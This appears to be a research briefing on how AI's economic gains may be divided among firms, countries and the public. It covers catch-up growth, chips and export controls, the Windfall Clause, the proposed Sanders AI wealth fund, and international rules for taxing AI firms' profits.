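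Davidson considers it unlikely but possible that one firm could outgrow the rest of the world. The firm would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else combined before rivals caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A firm that started with $1 trillion would have to double it every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI and robots can do all work, and at that rate the firm would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

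A leading country might also keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could end up with far more energy than all the others combined. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take over 90 percent of those resources, or whether its rivals would secure their own shares. But even if each country took resources in proportion to its output, the division could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, a leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually run out of technology to discover, and the others could catch up. They could not catch up in the same way if the leader already owned 90 percent of the solar system.

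### Why poor countries could fall behind

Poor countries could lose out even if no single country outgrew the rest. Many of them sell goods made with cheap labour, and AI could make labour less scarce. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how this could reduce a country's income while the world as a whole gets richer.

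In their model, world output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the capital share. A poor country owns no capital and exports goods made by its workers. A new technology lets firms use capital for some of the work, which raises α. Suppose there are 2 units of capital per worker and α rises from a third to a half. World output rises by 12 percent, but wages fall by 16 percent. The poor country's national income also falls by 16 percent, because wages are its only income.

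With 10 units of capital per worker, the same technology would raise wages by 10 percent, because the increase in total output would outweigh the fall in labour's share. Wages can also recover as owners build more capital. Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers gain in the long run if capital and labour are the only inputs and the long-run return on capital doesn't change. But if production also needs land or minerals, the owners of those resources can take the gains instead.

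A government can tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but nobody has the power to do that between countries. Countries that export natural resources could also lose if AI helps firms use less oil or metal.

Poor countries could also lose their route out of poverty. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was growing rice. It went into manufacturing instead, starting with simple goods made by low-wage workers and moving on to more complex ones. Factory exports brought in jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and firms learned how to run modern production. If robots in rich countries can make those simple goods more cheaply, a country starting today can't begin the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz also warn of "superstar countries", where a few AI firms serve the whole world and collect the profits. They expect China to be among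 the winners, since it no longer depends on cheap labour.

They wrote before ChatGPT, when the usual assumption was that machines would take routine and unskilled work first. Chatbots have turned out to be much better at office work than at sewing or farming. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) concedes that if robots remain limited, poor countries, which have plenty of young workers, could benefit by specialising in physical work. So the danger to poor countries depends heavily on how capable robots become.

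### The cost of adopting late

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is more worried that poor countries will get the technology late than that their incomes will fall. Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the technology of the industrial revolution eventually reached Mali. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker paid $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker might be paid $2,000. Firms in poor countries also pay higher interest, and often have less reliable electricity and fewer engineers.

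*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) calculates how much income a poor country would lose by adopting AI late. Suppose AI eventually adds B to the country's annual growth rate, but the boost comes D years late. Once the full boost has arrived, the country's income would have been e^(BD) times as high without the delay. In the paper's central case, the boost is 16 percentage points and the delay is 10 years, so income would have been about 5 times as high. If machines took over only half of the tasks that people now do, the boost would be 5.7 points and income would have been about 1.8 times as high.

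The 16 points come from another model of a fully automated economy, so they are an assumption rather than a forecast. The delay has more evidence behind it, since slow-adopting countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after fast-adopting ones and used them less intensively. The calculation leaves out trade, capital flows and the ownership of AI, any of which could raise or lower the result.

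Having access to a technology doesn't ensure that a country can use it well. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) used 1,097 five-year periods to measure how long countries take to leave the bottom group. On average, they took 16 years for capital per worker, 32 for education and skills, and 44 for productivity, meaning how much a country produces from the capital and skills it has. Countries with below-median education and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. This suggests that cheap chatbots alone won't close the gap between rich and poor countries, though it doesn't prove that schooling causes the difference, because better-educated countries also tend to have better managers, infrastructure and public institutions. AI would help poor countries catch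 up only if it helped them learn, adapt and apply new methods. If it mainly made skilled workers more productive, most of the gains could go to countries that already have many skilled workers.

IMF estimates for the near future are much smaller than Latham-Proença's, but they also show larger gains for rich countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., IMF, 2025) estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Coefficient Giving cites an IMF scenario in which high adoption adds about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. Neither estimate assumes full automation.

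### How far behind are the followers?

AI models spread much faster than their productive use. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

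Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lags by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Companies may also have stronger models they haven't released, which would make the true gap longer.

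The lag has not clearly shrunk or grown since 2024. Of the models Raschka compared on their release dates, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. This supports Davidson's view that copying is hard to stop, but it doesn't refute his critics, because a fixed delay matters more when growth is faster. In three months, an economy growing by 2 percent a year gains about half a percent, while one that doubled every month would grow eightfold.

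### Chips and export controls

Computing power is far more concentrated than models are. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The research group Epoch AI worked out these figures mainly from customs records, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of AI chips but only about 10 percent of computing power, which implies that its average chip is about half as powerful as those elsewhere. The article attributes this partly to export controls. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

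Export controls seem to have slowed China's build-up of computing power much more than they have slowed its best models. This still holds China back substantially, because the number of copies of a model a developer can run depends on its chips. If AI systems did most of the work, a country with a tenth of the world's computing power would have roughly a tenth of the world's AI workforce, even if its models were as good as anyone's. Controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, so they may work less well over time.

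A country with few chips can rent capacity abroad, as most already do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that the countries with the chips have priority access to them and legal authority over them. A supplier's government could cut off foreign customers in a shortage or a dispute.

### Where people use AI, and who gets paid

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with about one in seven in the rest of the world. The rate was around 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States, so a country doesn't need to lead in developing AI to lead in using it. But its people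 do need internet access, which about two billion people worldwide lack, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

A country can use AI heavily without keeping most of the money it generates. Suppose a German factory uses American AI to produce an extra 100, and the AI costs 10 to run in the United States. Three arrangements would divide the money very differently, before tax and ignoring what anyone paid for the factory.

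| | Added to German output | Added to German income | Added to US income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI firm has no rivals and charges 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Several AI firms compete and charge 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| An American AI firm owns the factory | 90 | 0 | 100 |

When a factory in Germany pays a high price for American AI, most of the value counts as an American export, even though the products are made in Germany. When an American firm owns the factory, the output counts as German and Germany can tax the profit, but the profit belongs to the American firm. A leading country could therefore collect much of the world's income without producing most of the world's goods, if its firms faced little competition or bought factories abroad.

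Open-weight models make it less likely that the leading country would keep the gains. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that cheap open models could destroy the leading developers' profit margins. It reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface for software developers handled at the end of March.

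But customers still have to pay for computing. When a company in Nairobi uses a Chinese open-weight model through an American host, the Chinese developer may earn nothing, and the payment goes to the host and the owners of its chips. So even if cheap models cost American AI developers much of their profit, American cloud companies and chip designers could keep earning from AI use worldwide as long as computing power remained scarce and mostly American.

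## How can firms be bound to share future profits with the public?

A firm can promise the public a share of its future profits, or a government can take one by law. Both are easier before the firm earns the profits, because owners give up part of an unlikely fortune more readily than part of one they already have.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) bases its proposal on that difference. Under a Windfall Clause, an AI firm signs a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. The payment depends on the firm's annual profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets.

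| Firm's profit as a share of gross world product | Payment on the profit within that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equal 2 percent of gross world product would pay about a tenth of them. The brackets grow with the world economy, so ordinary growth and inflation don't push a firm over a threshold.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the second bracket, where the rate is 1 percent. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product that year and would have owed nothing. If Nvidia earned $260 billion a year before tax, the first $125 billion would be exempt, because that is 0.1 percent of a gross world product of roughly $125 trillion. Nvidia would owe 1 percent of the other $135 billion, or about $1.35 billion, around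 half a percent of its profit. To reach the 20 percent bracket, it would have to earn more than $1.25 trillion a year, nearly five times as much. It would owe this money only if it had signed, and no leading AI firm appears to have done so.

The schedule also applies to each firm separately. If one firm earned 9 percent of gross world product, it would owe 1.6 percent of gross world product. If ten firms earned 0.9 percent each, they would owe 0.08 percent between them, a twentieth as much. The clause therefore suits a future in which one developer beats all the others. If developers, cloud companies and chip designers divided the same profit, they would owe far less in total.

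### Is the promise legal, and would it hold?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give company money to charity if the amount is reasonable and they reasonably judge that the gift benefits the company. In judging the amount, Delaware courts take guidance from the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A Windfall Clause payment could exceed that limit.

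O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The options were worth far less when Facebook granted them, and $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year.

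The argument gets weaker as success becomes more likely. If the firm had a 20 percent chance of reaching the same profit within ten years, the promise would cost about $340 billion, calculated the same way. Directors of a leading AI company would struggle to defend a gift of that size, so the best time to sign may already have passed for some firms. A smaller promise might still be lawful.

A signed contract would probably be enforceable, because American courts have traditionally upheld pledges to charity even when the donor received nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues also address the obvious ways to avoid payment. The contract can cover all of a firm's subsidiaries, so moving profits between them wouldn't reduce what the firm owes. If the firm sells its AI to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit and the firm owes a share of it.

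The firm's power is harder to deal with. A company that earned several percent of gross world product could fight in court for years, or lobby for a law that cancelled its debt. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients shares in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court, but they concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

Investors might also prefer firms that haven't signed. To avoid this, a signatory could owe the public shares instead of cash, and sell new investors preferred shares, whose claim on profits comes before the public's. But the more preferred shares it sold, the less profit would remain for the public.

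OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit. It dropped the caps in its October 2025 reorganisation, which gave the nonprofit ordinary shares and a warrant. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, the maker and the recipient of the promise were never fully separate. A Windfall Clause would be safer if the recipient were independent of the firm and had its own lawyers.

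### When firms would want to sign

A firm might commit to sharing future profits to earn goodwill or to head off heavier taxes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) suggest in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that sharing profits could also make an AI race less dangerous for the firms themselves.

The analysis starts from an earlier model in which several firms race to build transformative AI, which is powerful enough to change most important aspects of society irreversibly. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. If *e* is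 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.4, and its rival's is 0.2.

Now suppose both firms have promised to give away a share τ of the prize if they win. They also like the causes that would receive it, though less than keeping the money. Let *d* measure how bad a donation is for them on the same scale as *e*. The clause multiplies *e* by

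(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

If *d* is 0.4 and τ is 71 percent, *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Losing then matters so little that the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, and its rival's from 0.2 to 0.57. The leader gives away most of the prize but gains overall, because without sharing it would probably have lost everything in a disaster.

With these two firms' preferences and an average race, Bova and colleagues find that firms would promise even the whole prize if *d* was no more than 0.4 and they signed before knowing who was ahead. They are more willing when there are more competitors, because the race is more dangerous. A firm that is far ahead, with a lead of 0.5 or more, would choose full safety anyway, so the clause would only cost it money. The likely winner of a one-sided race is therefore the firm least likely to sign once the leader is known.

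Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms rarely want to leave it in the middle of a race. But a firm that has already won no longer needs to reassure its rivals, and it loses money by paying. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal but one will later gain from breaking it and can't bind itself not to. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the winner pays. It also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout could block it. The model's main result is about how careful firms would be, and it gives less reason to think that the public would ever receive the money.

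### The Sanders bill

A law can bind firms without their agreement. Bernie Sanders's proposed levy, set out in a Senate bill called the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies to give half their equity to a public wealth fund. Such a fund is a state-owned pool of investments whose returns go to citizens or to the budget.

The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, large AI models or advanced robotics. It would cover cloud companies and chip designers as well as developers. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, and the fund would receive half of the AI business.

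Companies would have to pay in newly created shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the fund, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. The fund would then own 100 of the 200 shares, and an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent.

If the firm that earned 100 in profit were subject to the levy and paid out everything left after tax, the 100 would be split as follows.

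| Recipient | Now | Under the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| US federal treasury | 21 | 21 |
| Public wealth fund | 0 | 39.5 |
| American shareholders | 64.5 | 32.3 |
| Foreign shareholders | 14.5 | 7.2 |

If the fund then paid everyone in the country equally, the poorer half of Americans would receive about 20 instead of less than 1. No other American proposal from 2026 would change the distribution nearly as much.

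*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and says that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which does come to more than $1,000 for each of about 345 million people. But the fund would own shares, and large American companies typically pay dividends of only about 1 percent of their market value. Many AI developers pay none. A 1 percent dividend would bring in $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

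The fund could sell shares to raise the rest, though the bill bars any payment that would require it to. It could also use its votes to demand higher dividends, which would leave the companies with less to invest. The bill only authorises the 5 percent. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could approve less, or spend it on health care, education or housing instead of payments.

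Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to put representatives on each company's board, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could do so even at the expense of the company's other owners.

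Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and told Fortune (2026) that it had no other official sponsors. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) also lists one sponsor, and shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the day it was introduced. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

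### Stakes that firms offer or governments buy

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The company wants every citizen to have a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets", according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes this and its other ideas as "early and exploratory". In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that the company had discussed going further and giving the US government 5 percent of its equity.

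Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the aim is to let Americans share in the gains and has suggested that other AI companies do the same. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mention less generous motives, such as pleasing President Trump or winning government contracts. A gift could serve all of these purposes.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for progressive taxation in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and suggested that the tax might be aimed at AI companies. He also wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Some pledges of this kind, such as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half their wealth, aren't binding. Entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge, however, legally commit to donating a percentage of what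 they receive when they sell their shares. Under both pledges, the donor chooses who benefits. According to Sanders' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

Trump likes the idea of public stakes but seems to want companies to offer them. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the companies' shares to fund Trump Accounts, tax-favoured investment accounts for American children. The investor Brad Gerstner, who led the campaign for those accounts, has suggested that AI companies donate stock voluntarily.

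A future president or Congress could undo a fund by selling its shares and spending the money elsewhere. Taking money back from accounts that already belong to millions of children would be much harder. But adults without eligible children would receive nothing directly from the accounts. The accounts must also hold broad funds of American shares, so the government would have to sell donated AI stock before depositing the proceeds, or change the law.

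None of this had become a definite plan by late summer. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 28, 2026) notes that the White House had released no details as of July. The Trump administration has already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum, in some cases by converting government loans into equity. Trump also ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025.

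The sums on offer are modest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. That is about $175 per American, which would be a one-time payment if the government sold the stake.

Governments can also buy shares while companies are young. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had received both government and private venture capital, in which 71 percent got the government money first. Buying shares takes nothing from existing owners, but the public bears the loss if the company fails. Shares in the leading companies would be very expensive now, and a board can resist an unwelcome buyer. O'Keefe and colleagues note that companies commonly have defences that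 stop anyone from acquiring more than 10 to 15 percent of their shares.

### Lessons from Alaska and Norway

Supporters of an AI fund often cite oil as a precedent. Alaska and Norway both turned oil income into lasting public wealth, but they protected it in different ways.

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's oil fund |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | At least 25% of the state's royalties and lease payments for minerals, but no share of its oil taxes | All of the state's net income from petroleum, including a 78% tax on oil companies' profits |
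| Legal protection | The state constitution reserves the principal for investment | An ordinary law, plus a spending guideline that parliament adopted in 2001 |
| What comes out | About 5% of the fund's average value a year, for dividends and the state budget | About 3% of the fund's value a year over time, all for the state budget |
| What politicians changed | They stopped following the dividend formula in 2016 | They lowered the guideline from 4% to 3% in 2017 |

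Alaska has the stronger legal rule, but its citizens have been less certain of what they will get. The constitution protects the fund's principal but does not provide for a dividend. A law passed in the early 1980s tied the payment to the fund's average income over five years. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve each dividend, regardless of the formula. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary government, so a larger dividend leaves less for services such as schools and police. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders' bill. Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been well over $3,000.

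Norway's parliament could change its fund's rules with a simple majority, but it has mostly kept to them because the main parties agree on them. The rules let governments spend more in a recession, as they did in 2020. Norwegians benefit from withdrawals through public services or lower taxes, not an annual cheque. A 3 percent withdrawal is worth almost $12,000 per citizen.

The two funds differ most in size. Alaska's is worth about $89 billion, and Norway's is more than twenty times as large. Norway produced more oil and gas, but it also saved almost all of its government's petroleum income, while Alaska spent most of its own as it came in. Whoever runs an AI fund would also have to decide each year how much of its income to save and how much to spend.

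The Sanders bill shares a weakness of Alaska's fund, which is that lawmakers must approve the payment every year, and it lacks the constitutional protection that Alaska gives its fund's principal. A later Congress could cut the payments or abolish the fund with an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment would be far harder to reverse, but three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it.

An AI fund would also have a weaker claim to its assets than an oil fund. Alaska and Norway owned the oil, so companies needed their permission to extract it, whereas the shares of AI companies already belong to investors. Sanders replies that AI firms built their products from public knowledge, including books, art and computer code, so the public should own part of the result. That is a moral argument for giving the public a share, but it doesn't imply that the share should be half.

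Norway invests its oil money in thousands of foreign companies so that its wealth doesn't depend on oil. A fund made up of AI shares would instead tie public wealth to AI. If AI replaced many workers and made its owners rich, the fund would rise as wages fell, so it would work as insurance. But it would shrink if the AI boom ended, perhaps in a recession that also put people out of work. A government could reduce this risk by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, but the fund would then provide less insurance.

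### A government that regulates what it owns

A government that owns part of a company gains when the company grows, so it might regulate less strictly. Axios notes that this incentive fits Trump's existing preference for light regulation of AI. American Action Forum adds that companies could use their connection to the government to win public contracts or rules that keep out new competitors.

A donated stake in a single AI company gives the government a more serious conflict of interest than corporate tax does. Through corporate tax, the government already shares in profits, whichever company earns them. If it also owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain when OpenAI took Anthropic's customers.

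A public fund that owned half of every AI company would have no reason to favour one of them, but it would earn more if they stopped undercutting each other. The public would then receive larger dividends but pay higher prices for AI. Since users seem to get most of the value from today's chatbots, they could easily lose more than they gained. The Sanders bill forbids the fund from coordinating the companies, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every board representative has the same goals.

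Non-voting shares would reduce these dangers, and O'Keefe and colleagues recommend them for a Windfall Clause that pays in stock. Such shares wouldn't satisfy Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But a government could collect income through non-voting shares and control risks separately, through regulation that applies to every company.

### Dilution, investment and falling share prices

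Payment in shares avoids a common difficulty with wealth taxes, because taking half of a company's shares doesn't require valuing the company. Valuation still affects the annual payout. For companies without a market price, the Treasury would base the payout partly on recent transactions or appraisals.

Existing owners would lose half their stake without compensation and would probably sue. The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge the levy's constitutionality. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes but also gives Congress broad power to tax, and the bill calls the transfer an excise tax. Courts have not had to decide whether a tax can take half of a company.

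The effect on investment could be larger than the phrase "one-time tax" in Sanders' press release suggests. Whenever a company issued more shares, the bill would require it to issue enough to the fund to keep the public stake at 50 percent. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sold $10 billion of new shares, raising its value to $1.01 trillion. The fund's half would grow from $500 billion to $505 billion without the fund paying anything, at the expense of the earlier private owners. Paying staff in shares would have the same effect. Companies would therefore have good reason to borrow instead, or to build fewer data centres.

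The $200 million threshold would cause trouble too. If a start-up worth $10 billion had $199 million in sales, its owners would lose about $5 billion by letting it sell slightly more. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid such a jump, so a firm always keeps at least half of any extra profit. A law could do the same by taking a small percentage at first and raising it as the company grew.

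Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill has a rule against this that applies if a company's managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. The rule might bind existing companies, but it couldn't stop founders from starting new ones elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that AI's potential profits are so large that investors would still fund firms in return for half of them. This argument is more convincing for a Windfall Clause than for a levy on every sizeable AI company, because the clause takes little unless a firm becomes richer than any in history. Companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres before they make a profit depend heavily on willing investors.

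The fund's $7 trillion value is also based on share prices from June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service describes American share valuations in August as historically high. If the companies lost 30 percent of their value, a 5 percent payout would fall to about $710 a person. Sanders' office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would lose the same percentage as any other shareholder, and the payments people had come to rely on would shrink by that percentage too.

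### Who is left out

All the American plans for a public fund would pay Americans. The findings in Sanders' bill describe AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but the bill would pay only people in the United States. A writer in Kenya or India whose work helped train a model would get nothing. Foreign shareholders, including any pension savers, would lose half their holdings, as American shareholders would.

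American voters are more likely to support a fund that pays them, and Congress has no duty to share the country's tax revenue with foreigners. But such a fund would leave most of the public's share in the country where the firms are based. O'Keefe and colleagues regard the ability to pay people anywhere as a main advantage of the Windfall Clause over national taxes. A firm could sign a clause that sent most of the money to the world's poorest people without waiting for any government to agree.

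Signing would still be the firm's choice. Other governments can't make an American company sign, and they can't vote on how an American fund spends its money. But they can, on their own authority, tax the business that AI firms do within their borders, as far as international tax agreements allow.

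## Which countries may tax the profits of AI firms under today's agreements?

International agreements already determine which governments may tax a multinational's profits, and they mostly favour the company's home country. Suppose a hospital in Munich buys an AI service from a Californian company that runs it on servers in Texas. Under the US–German tax treaty, Germany generally can't tax the company's profit on the sale, however many German customers the company has.

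### Permanent establishment

Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, traces these rules to the League of Nations, which produced the first model tax treaties in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same profit. More than 3,000 treaties between pairs of countries now follow much the same pattern. A country may tax a foreign firm's business profits only if the firm has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office, shop or factory. Someone who regularly signs contracts for the firm can also count as one. The country may tax only the profit that the establishment earns.

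An AI firm can serve a whole country without having a permanent establishment there. Under the usual reading of the treaties, a website isn't a permanent establishment, but a server can be if the firm owns or controls it. An AI firm that buys cloud capacity in Frankfurt from Amazon usually doesn't control the servers. If it built its own German data centre, Germany could tax roughly what a contractor would earn for running the computers. The rest of the profit would belong to whichever company owned the model.

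Many AI firms open foreign offices, but these often earn little taxable profit. Typically, the parent pays a local subsidiary to do marketing or support, at cost plus a small margin. If the subsidiary costs €10 million a year to run and the margin is 5 percent, its taxable profit is €500,000, even if local customers pay the parent €1 billion.

Treaties restrict only the countries that sign them. Kenya has no income tax treaty with the United States, and since the end of 2024 it has treated 10 percent of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxed that at 30 percent, so the company owes 3 percent of its Kenyan sales. Either country can end a treaty, usually by giving six months' notice, as the United States did with Hungary in 2022. But if a country ended its treaty with the United States, its investors would face American taxes of up to 30 percent on dividends, instead of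 the treaty's lower rate.

### Moving the model on paper

A multinational can also influence which country its profit appears in. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI firms can avoid tax by transferring intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Suppose German customers pay 100 for AI that costs 30 to run. If the American parent owns the model, the profit of 70 appears in the United States, and Germany gets no tax from it. If an affiliate in a country with no corporate tax owns the foreign rights, the company that makes the sale can pay that affiliate a royalty of 65, which leaves only 5 to tax where the seller is based and still nothing for Germany.

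Tax authorities require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. This is hard to check for a leading AI model, because developers rarely sell the full rights to one. A firm can also move the rights early, while they are still cheap. Facebook valued the rights it transferred to its Irish subsidiary in 2010 at about $6 billion, and the US tax authority later valued them at about $20 billion. In 2025 a US court set a figure much closer to Facebook's.

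Recent American law has reduced the tax savings from moving intellectual property abroad. Since 2026, US companies have paid about 14 percent on much of their income from foreign sales if they keep the intellectual property at home, and at least 12.6 percent on most of what their foreign affiliates earn. Where the property is held still affects how much tax goes to the US Treasury and how much to a country like Ireland.

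### Amount A

The most serious attempt to give customers' countries a share of the profit is a rule called Amount A. It would let a country tax some of a large multinational's profit even if the company had no permanent establishment there. The rule is in Pillar One, the first part of a two-part reform. According to Modern Diplomacy (2021), 137 countries and jurisdictions agreed to the reform in October 2021. They negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

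BDO's *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* sets out the formula. It would apply to groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and profit above 10 percent of revenue. Countries where the customers are would get the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that 10 percent margin, divided according to sales. An AI firm with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €40 billion would be treated like this:

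| | € billion |
|---|---|
| Profit | 40 |
| Profit within the 10% margin | 10 |
| Profit above the margin | 30 |
| Quarter of that, reassigned to customers' countries | 7.5 |
| Tax base of a country with 5% of sales | 0.375 |

The last figure, €375 million, is the profit the country could tax. At a rate of 25 percent it would collect about €94 million. If it could tax 5 percent of the whole profit, in line with its share of sales, it would collect €500 million. It might collect less than €94 million. Simmons & Simmons' *OECD publishes Amount A Multilateral Convention* explains that a country's allocation shrinks if it already taxes some of the group's excess profit in other ways.

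Amount A would never reassign more than a quarter of a firm's profit, however profitable AI became. Some of an American firm's reassigned profit would stay in the United States, because American customers count too. The rule would not have applied to AI developers in their loss-making years, but it would have applied to profitable cloud companies and chip designers because it covers most industries. The OECD estimated in 2023 that Amount A would reassign about $200 billion of profit a year and raise between $17 billion and $32 billion in extra tax.

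Governments couldn't introduce Amount A through national laws alone, because their existing treaties forbid them to tax foreign firms without a permanent establishment. They needed a new treaty that would override the old ones and oblige the countries that now tax the profit to give relief. The treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 30 countries that together held at least 600 of the 999 points it assigns. Each country's points depend largely on how many of the affected companies have their headquarters there. The United States has 486 points and all the other countries together have 513, so the treaty can't take effect without the United States. American ratification would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

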